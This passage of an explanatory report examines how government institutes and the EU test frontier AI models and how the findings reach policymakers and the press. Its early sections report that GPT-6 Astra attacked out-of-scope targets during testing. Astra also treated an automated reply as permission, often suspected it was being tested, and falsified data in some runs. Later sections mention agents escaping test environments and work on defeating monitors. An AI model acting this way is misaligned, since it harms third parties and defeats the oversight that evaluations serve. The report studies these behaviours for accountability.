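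The results may differ partly because the tests tempted the model with different kinds of targets. In OpenAI's honeypot test, the forbidden target was part of the test's own infrastructure, while UK AISI's scenario offered targets on what looked like the open internet. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and it built the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident to see whether that training carries over to an unfamiliar situation. It seems to have carried over to the honeypots but not reliably to UK AISI's scenario. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, draws a similar distinction. OpenAI's results are evidence that Astra behaved better in the tested settings, but they do not establish that it will respect its scope everywhere.

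Another possibility is that the 29.2% partly reflects greater skill. It counts completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Sol might have attempted attacks nearly as often but completed fewer. Skill cannot be the whole explanation, because UK AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models. Astra was more careful in that it often requested permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had identified the reply in its reasoning as probably automated.

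The system card also includes a UK AISI figure for Astra of 60 out of 499 runs, or 12% (95% Wilson interval 9% to 15%). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 29.2%. The difference in definitions doesn't obviously explain it either, because completed supply-chain attacks are a narrower category than the out-of-scope behaviour described in the card and should be rarer. UK AISI may have used different scenarios or a different version of the model for the later figure. Until the reason is known, it is safer to compare 29.2% only with the 6.3% for Sol published alongside it.

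In summarizing UK AISI's findings, OpenAI was frank about what Astra had done but gave no rate for Sol, the model Astra replaced. Readers of the card on release day could learn that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its scope, but not that it did so more often than Sol. UK AISI may not have had the comparison ready, since it was still running follow-up experiments. Even so, the card's general conclusion, that Astra was the better-aligned model, appeared without its most important counterexample.

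OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, omitted even more. It described Astra as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" and did not mention UK AISI's finding. Many more people will read a one-page overview than section 8.8 of a very long system card. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

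The two organisations agree that Astra often suspects it is being tested, which is an important weakness in all these tests. OpenAI found signs of this in 9.6% of its replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo found them in 41.1% of its samples at one reasoning setting. UK AISI reported that Astra frequently considered whether its environment was a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it.

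Such awareness could bias the two sets of results in opposite directions. If Astra behaves well because it suspects it is being watched, OpenAI's low rates understate the risk. If it attacks because it recognises that the targets are fake, UK AISI's high rate overstates it. OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. UK AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still attack real ones.

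For anyone who uses Astra, the most practical finding may be that clear instructions help. When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the attack rate fell from 12% to 0.4%. The remaining risk is small for a single run but adds up over thousands. The 0.4% comes from two cases in 500, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%, or between one and 15 attacks per thousand runs of this kind.

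Some outside evaluators reported favourable results. UK AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being prompted to. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had so little time for the evaluation and Astra was so often aware that it was being tested.

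### Dependence on goodwill

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, even if nobody orders it to be. It might soften its wording, delay publishing until interest in the release has passed, or avoid tests that the developer would dislike. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that publicly available information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

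The Astra case partly supports this objection, because the developer's account came out first and the unfavourable comparison with Sol was published more than three weeks later. But the case is also evidence against it, because UK AISI did publish the comparison, under a title that named the model and described what it had done. In August UK AISI had also reported unsanctioned actions by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the incident was embarrassing for UK AISI too. OpenAI noted that the agents had received no explicit rules on how to use the internet, and UK AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. In October UK AISI published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

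UK AISI does not seem to have lost access to OpenAI's models because of these publications. OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in mid-November. The company did not dispute the result, at least in TRT Haber's account, but said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. This is a fair response to a test of a model without safeguards, but it leaves open how strong the safeguards are.

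Developers have their own reasons to keep cooperating, because they learn about failures before their customers do and a government's confirmation is more useful to them than another favourable test of their own. An institute is also independent in a way that many private auditors are not, because the government pays for its work. But the list of critical findings can't be relied on too heavily, because outsiders can't tell from it whether an institute published every serious problem it found or only half of them. A public register of pre-deployment tests, even one that recorded only the model, the subject and the start date of each test, would at least let outsiders know when a report was missing.

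Brundage and colleagues would go further and give auditors access to a company's internal records and staff. They propose four levels of assurance, the two highest of which are not yet feasible. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which outsiders examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, auditors would see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The company could correct factual errors in the auditors' reports but not influence the conclusions.

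In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. This could ease the shortage of time, since evaluators who are already there when training ends would not have to fit all their work into the last few days before release. They could also examine safety measures that outsiders never see. UK AISI has done some work of this kind and reported in July 2026 on its attempts to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. The pledge is a weak answer to the objection until the companies carry it out, and even then its value would depend largely on the terms. If a company could choose its evaluators, dismiss them or approve what they publish, the evaluators would know more than UK AISI did about Astra but would be no freer to report what they knew.

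## What changes when the evaluator has legal powers, as in the European Union?

In the European Union, a developer cannot lawfully refuse a government evaluation of its model or choose who carries it out. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to require these evaluations and decide who conducts them. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office, a member of the Network. The Act also requires evaluators to protect what they learn, so the public may not learn more from these evaluations than it does from UK AISI's, despite the stronger access.

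The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers, the companies that supply these models, must address risks of large-scale harm. These include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber-attacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

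### The powers and their conditions

Four articles of the AI Act contain the European Commission's main powers. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations, Article 93 covers measures against a model, and Article 101 covers fines.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request a provider's documentation and any other information necessary to check compliance | It must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
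| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may include source code | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Either the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
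| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

Article 93 uses the word "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million.

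Evaluations have a legal function in the European Union that they lack in Britain. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Somewhat oddly, Article 93 attaches no such condition to the harsher step of withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission can also make remedies proposed by a provider binding.

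The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, explains that access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Such standards would have helped Apollo Research in its short evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging that could record the evaluators' activity, which makes it much harder for the provider to collect the test questions.

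The Commission normally finds outside experts by publishing a call for applications. It can also directly appoint members of the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, managers and staff, and any contracts with providers in at least the previous 12 months. Firms that test models for developers, as Irregular did for OpenAI, may therefore find it harder to qualify. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

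Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and give access to the documents behind the findings. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, when a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings. It then needs only a prima facie finding (one that appears correct at first sight) that the provider has broken the law.

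### The Code of Practice

The Act states most of these companies' duties in general terms. For the details, companies can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

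Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The full report may follow up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company has to explain why it finds the risks acceptable, how it ran its evaluations, what they showed and which safeguards it uses. It is not applying for permission and can release the model without waiting for a reply.

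The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these to do some of the transcript checking that helped the Network's members in their pilot, but five samples may be too few to reveal grading errors. If an automated grader misjudges 10% of answers, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five random samples will contain none of its mistakes.

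Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

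ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. This is somewhat simplified. The Act requires providers to evaluate such models and try to make them fail, but the detailed duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code, which allows exceptions.

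The public receives much less information than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary must still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. If all of a company's models count as similarly safe or safer models, it doesn't have to publish a summary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra goes well beyond this minimum, so the Code will probably make more difference to developers that would otherwise publish little.

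### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers.

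In one set of requests, the AI Office asked about safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler reported that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead readers who know the rest of the Act because, as Mondaq explained, companies need not answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, has no such exemption, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

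The Commission soon took a harder tone in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. It would need them for any serious test of AI agents, because agents had already broken out of the developers' own test environments.

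At first the Commission did not name the companies it had questioned. In October Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office was still analysing the first replies when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe.

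Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company can't report behaviour it has missed, so a request for information won't uncover it. Somebody has to test the model or examine its logs to find it.

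By early December the Commission had apparently announced no evaluation under Article 92, formal proceedings or fines concerning a general-purpose model. It may have begun an evaluation without announcing it.

### Who gets the evidence

Legal powers have so far given the regulator more evidence but produced hardly any new public evidence about how models behave, partly because of the AI Act's confidentiality rules. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, an introductory passage that explains the purpose of these rules, everyone who applies the Act should protect trade secrets, security interests and the integrity of legal proceedings. Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must also keep sensitive information confidential, so although they are more independent of the developer than private testers under contract, they are not free to publish whatever they find.

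Article 92 and the implementing regulation neither require nor forbid the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. During formal proceedings, the Commission may disclose information that a company calls confidential if the Commission rejects that claim or finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has one week to object. The Commission could probably publish a short assessment with the model's name, the type of test and the score, since these facts need not reveal a trade secret. In September, however, it declined even to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

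The AI Office has published material on how companies and evaluators should work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment in the Code, which requires signatories to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on the skills and independence that external evaluators need. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought experts' views on embedded evaluations, the kind of arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. These publications may improve later tests, but they do not assess particular models.

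The Act adds most clearly to public evidence by requiring all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The AI Office is now pursuing providers that have not done so. The summaries are useful to authors and publishers who want to know whether a company used their work, but they provide very little evidence about whether a model can attack a network or help someone make a weapon.

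Insiders can also give the AI Office information in confidence. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) described a secure inbox where employees and contractors can report problems anonymously. Companies that build products on another firm's model have a separate complaints channel. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, so the public cannot use it to challenge a developer's safety evaluation.

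### Gains and costs compared with voluntary testing

The law lets the Commission demand access to models, but there is no public example of it using this power to test one. UK AISI, by contrast, has repeatedly tested models before release with the developers' consent. The Commission has also not yet used its power to fine, although the threat of fines may already influence companies. The companies' replies to the August requests are only weak evidence of that influence, because they might have answered an informal letter too.

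Secrecy is a documented drawback of evaluation by a regulator, seen in both the confidentiality rules and the Commission's refusal to give details. But it is not unique to regulators, since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments even though it has no power to compel developers.

There is less evidence that legal powers make companies guarded. Mondaq advises providers to review and verify their answers thoroughly before sending them, so lawyers are at least recommending caution. That caution may improve the answers, since a company can be fined for incorrect or misleading ones. It is plausible that developers will volunteer less to an authority that can punish them than to an institute that cannot, but this is only an argument. Mätzler described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative, which provides a baseline for later comparison.

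The claim that legal powers slow publication is also unproven. A regulator that publishes an unfavourable result may later have to defend it in court, and the company has a right to respond before any fine. UK AISI faced no such procedure when it published its findings on Astra's supply-chain attacks. The EU had gone four months without publishing an evaluation, but the AI Office was still recruiting staff and setting up its test environments, so the law may not be the reason. The claim will be easier to judge once the AI Office has completed an evaluation and has to decide what to publish.

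## How do findings reach policymakers and the public?

Few ministers or newspaper readers will study a post about token budgets and error margins. Most people learn of an institute's findings from officials, regulators or journalists, who shorten them and often start by cutting the conditions under which they hold.

### Briefings, parliamentary papers and technical posts

Confidential briefings leave little public record, but ministers sometimes reveal what they have learned. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI had tested it and considered it the most cyber-capable model it had evaluated. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported his remarks the week before finance chiefs from the Bank of England and the Treasury were due to discuss the threat to the financial system.

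An open letter to business leaders is better evidence that ministers see some findings early. On 15 April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that UK AISI had found frontier models' capabilities to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. UK AISI had arrived at a faster estimate internally in February, but it did not explain the method in a post until May. The ministers apparently had the figure, and used it in public, about a month before outsiders could examine the method. UK AISI's November letter to the prime minister also began as private advice, and became public only at his request.

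Developers also brief officials. According to the law firm CMS (2026), Anthropic agreed to a request from the Bank of England's governor to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences. Officials have good reason to want an institute's account of a model as well if they have heard only the developer's.

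Other public bodies pass findings on to Parliament. In a letter to the MP Dame Meg Hillier, the governor of the Bank of England wrote that GPT-5.5 had shown a step change in cyber capability, and cited UK AISI's evaluation in a footnote. The Bank must also by law present its *Financial Stability Report* to Parliament, and the July 2026 edition discussed frontier AI. MPs who receive a finding this way get the regulator's interpretation of it, though they can use the letter's footnote to find the original evaluation.

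UK AISI's technical posts are for people who run computer systems or do research. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud platform. Security teams elsewhere could try the same exercise. In June 2026 UK AISI introduced RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that checks whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks. These posts probably have few readers, but some of those readers can use the findings directly.

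### Two reports for a wider readership

Two longer publications, both with ties to UK AISI, summarise the state of advanced AI for non-specialists. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, mainly presents the institute's own measurements. In the International AI Safety Report, independent experts review existing research. Its second edition came out in February 2026.

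The trends report pools two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. UK AISI does not name the models in its charts because it wants to show the direction of progress, not rank companies. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models' completion rate rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. The report also covers surveys and experiments with people. In one survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day.

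Some of UK AISI's figures are easy to misread even in the original publication. It reports that models now exceed PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%, not 98%.

In another experiment, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who used only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The AI group's odds would then have been 4.7 times that, or 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%. The AI group would have been 2.7 times as likely to succeed, which is a large effect, but a newspaper could easily misreport it as "4.7 times as likely".

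The International AI Safety Report goes back to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. They make no specific policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same report. The published list of nominating countries includes every member of the ten-member Network except the United States, as well as China, India and Saudi Arabia, which are not members.

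The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and UK AISI provides nine of the 14 people in its secretariat. The other five come from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the official press release, described the secretariat's job as "operational support". A secretariat can have some influence through the way it organises the work, but UK AISI's role does not make the report a UK AISI publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers.

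In its trends report, UK AISI can include results that nobody else has, but outsiders cannot check most of them because the tests are private and the models unnamed. Bengio and colleagues can compare results from many sources, but they have to wait for others to do the research. The two reports give different figures for programming tasks, but both can be true because they use different standards of success. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents can reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, while the trends report's figure of an hour is for a model that succeeds 40% of the time.

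An annual review also goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team therefore added shorter Key Updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025, as PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explained. Even so, the February 2026 edition appeared two months before Mythos Preview. The edition's warning is still relevant that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities before release.

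Journalists kept at least one important qualification from the report. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* said that the report describes the current situation and does not recommend particular policies. The newspaper also expected the report to frame the debate at the AI summit in India that month, but that prediction is not evidence that it did.

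Australia uses the international report to inform its own public. The Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings and names the Australians involved, including Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, who sits on the advisory panel, and four civil society and industry groups. The department's *Second key update* (2025) presents the November update in the same way. This is a sensible approach for a country with such a new institute, because it can inform people without first building a large testing programme. UK AISI mostly publishes its own results, and in May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with the Australian institute.

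### The open-weight gap in the news

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Some readers received a more general version of this claim.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. In the first, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second test used cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

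DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range. It fell below Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then, so it must have trailed the frontier by more than seven months there. UK AISI's opening summary therefore already simplifies the results by giving a lag of four to seven months for both models. The institute treated the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. It also warned that the results cover only cyber capabilities and do not support conclusions about others.

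On 20 July, the Indian news broadcaster NDTV ran an article headlined "Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before". NDTV correctly reported the models and the number of months, but did not mention that UK AISI had tested the models on cyber tasks. A reader would naturally conclude that Chinese models were four to seven months behind in general.

NDTV also quoted Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, who said that what used to take ten months now takes four and that soon there would be no gap. He had compared the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoints fell much less, from eight months to five and a half. UK AISI was uncertain whether the gap would change, and would not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

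The headline may still be partly true. In the trends report, UK AISI had used outside data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months, and found that it had narrowed over two years. But from January 2025, the size of the gap depended on which tests the institute used. The July estimate measured something else, so it cannot be used to check the headline.

NDTV presented Kimi K3, another Chinese model, as further evidence of China's progress because it had topped a popular coding leaderboard. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. A model can evidently lead in one area and trail well behind in another, even when the two are as closely related as programming and hacking.

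Other outlets were more careful. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) had a headline as general as NDTV's, but its first sentence limited the claim to cyber capabilities. The Decoder kept "cyber" in its headline, though it gave only the lower figure of four months. It also reported that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap model several months behind the frontier may be a more pressing concern for defenders than an expensive one at the frontier.

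### How fast are cyber capabilities growing?

The ministers' claim that capabilities were doubling every four months traces back to UK AISI's estimates of time horizons for its short cyber tasks, which are based on how long a human expert would need for each task. For instance, the institute expected Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

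UK AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A small change in d makes a large difference over a year. The table applies several doubling times to a starting horizon of 16 minutes. The table is only an illustration, because UK AISI does not treat the curve as a prediction.

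| Doubling time | Origin | Growth in one year | 16 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | UK AISI, November 2025 | 2.8-fold | 45 minutes |
| 5.0 months | Slowest February estimate after leaving out one model | 5.3-fold | 84 minutes |
| 4.7 months | UK AISI, February 2026 | 5.9-fold | 94 minutes |
| 4.1 months | Fastest February estimate after leaving out one model | 7.6-fold | 122 minutes |
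| 4 months | Ministers' letter, April 2026 | 8-fold | 128 minutes |

The ministers may have rounded 4.7 months down, or they may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview. That model and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the February trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

More seriously, the ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling, whereas UK AISI had measured the length of certain cyber tasks. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable, let alone twice as dangerous. UK AISI's own wording was also somewhat loose. The summary of its trends report says that "performance in some areas" doubles every eight months. The report states only further down that this refers to the length of cyber tasks and that eight months is an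 estimated upper bound, so progress could have been faster.

Journalists repeated the broader version. Citing the ministers' letter, Tom Quinn wrote on the technology news site Digit that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, though he restored the word "cyber", which the letter had left out of this claim.

Coverage of the May post, which explained the method, was generally better. Help Net Security reported the token limit, the uncertainty about whether there was a new trend, and that the newest models had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. It also quoted UK AISI's warning that the results do not show how models would perform against defended systems. It did not mention the weaknesses in the human comparison or that there were only six long tasks, few enough that a different selection could have changed the estimate.

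CyberScoop rounded 4.7 months to about five and kept the source's caveat that the latest results might be an isolated jump. The National CIO Review's headline, *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*, was much less faithful to the source. The two models had surpassed a trend line, which is not a benchmark. Even the newer version of Mythos Preview failed seven of its ten attempts on the Cooling Tower range.

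Caveats about what a finding means seem to survive better than caveats about how the institute obtained it. This is understandable, because a reader can follow "this may be a one-off jump" without knowing anything about the test. UK AISI could state the most important technical limits just as plainly and put them next to the main number. For example, "We have only six long tasks" would easily fit in a headline paragraph.

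### What policymakers did with the findings

Several British documents from 2026 cite UK AISI's results, so the use of those results in policy is well documented, but it is harder to show that any of them changed a decision.

In their April letter, Kendall and Jarvis used the evaluation of Mythos Preview to explain why businesses had to act. They asked company leaders to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the government's Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for a free early warning service. They acknowledged that the government recommends the same measures against ordinary cyber-attacks.

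Six days later Natalie Black, director for infrastructure at Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to the operators of essential services that Ofcom oversees. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told them to assess the security risks from frontier models and take appropriate action. A letter from a regulator carries more weight than general advice because these companies already have legal duties on security. But it created no new duty, and Black also relied on the ministers' letter and on guidance from the national cyber agency, the NCSC.

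The two letters described the same evaluation differently. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier models, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. The letters may refer to different parts of the evaluation, but a company that received both could reasonably wonder whether the new model was a small or large advance. UK AISI's own phrase, "a step up", could mean either, and stating the size of the change more clearly might have prevented the confusion.

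The strongest evidence that findings affect regulation, though not conclusive, comes from the Bank of England. Its Financial Policy Committee concluded in July that advances in frontier AI since December 2025 had increased the risks to financial stability. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade association, noted that UK AISI's tests were part of the evidence. It also reported that the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risks. If the new rules refer to UK AISI's findings, that will be fairly clear evidence that a test contributed to a legal requirement. The consultation alone doesn't show this, since regulators had other reasons to be concerned about cyber risk.

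Other statements are better described as claims of influence. UK AISI says that it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, and works with organisations such as the NCSC, which advise businesses. *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, names UK AISI as one reason why Britain was well placed to handle the risks. It also repeats the Bank's call for more international coordination on testing models before wider deployment. The letter shows that the institute has a good reputation at the Bank, but not that a particular finding led to the Bank's position.

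In May 2026, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in a joint statement that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled cyber practitioner could achieve, and do so faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. They told financial firms to find and fix vulnerabilities more quickly, but added that the statement introduced no new expectations. UK AISI's tests would be an obvious basis for the claim, and "practitioner" is the name of one of its difficulty levels. But the three bodies named the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and not UK AISI, and they did not mention that UK AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders. Without a reference, a bank cannot tell whether the claim rests on those tests, on the NCSC's own knowledge or on what the developers had said about their models.

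## What happened to public model assessments in the United States?

CAISI published five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, and apparently none of any model since. People familiar with the matter told reporters that the administration had ordered it to stop, although two of the five assessments came out after the reported order. American officials and journalists have therefore had little new to quote since the summer of 2026, while their British counterparts can quote the findings that UK AISI publishes.

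### The first DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan, which South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) dates to July 2025, directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published the first results on 30 September. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies.

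The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI published scores for most of these models again in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The second column shows the higher of GPT-5's and Opus 4's scores. Those two models are closed, and the other three have open weights.

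| Benchmark | Best closed American model | gpt-oss (US) | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
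| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was at least 30 points behind the best closed model on both cyber benchmarks, but only one to eight points behind on the knowledge and science tests. The official summary did not mention that DeepSeek did better than gpt-oss, the American alternative for companies that wanted to download a model and run it on their own computers, on all six benchmarks that did not test hacking.

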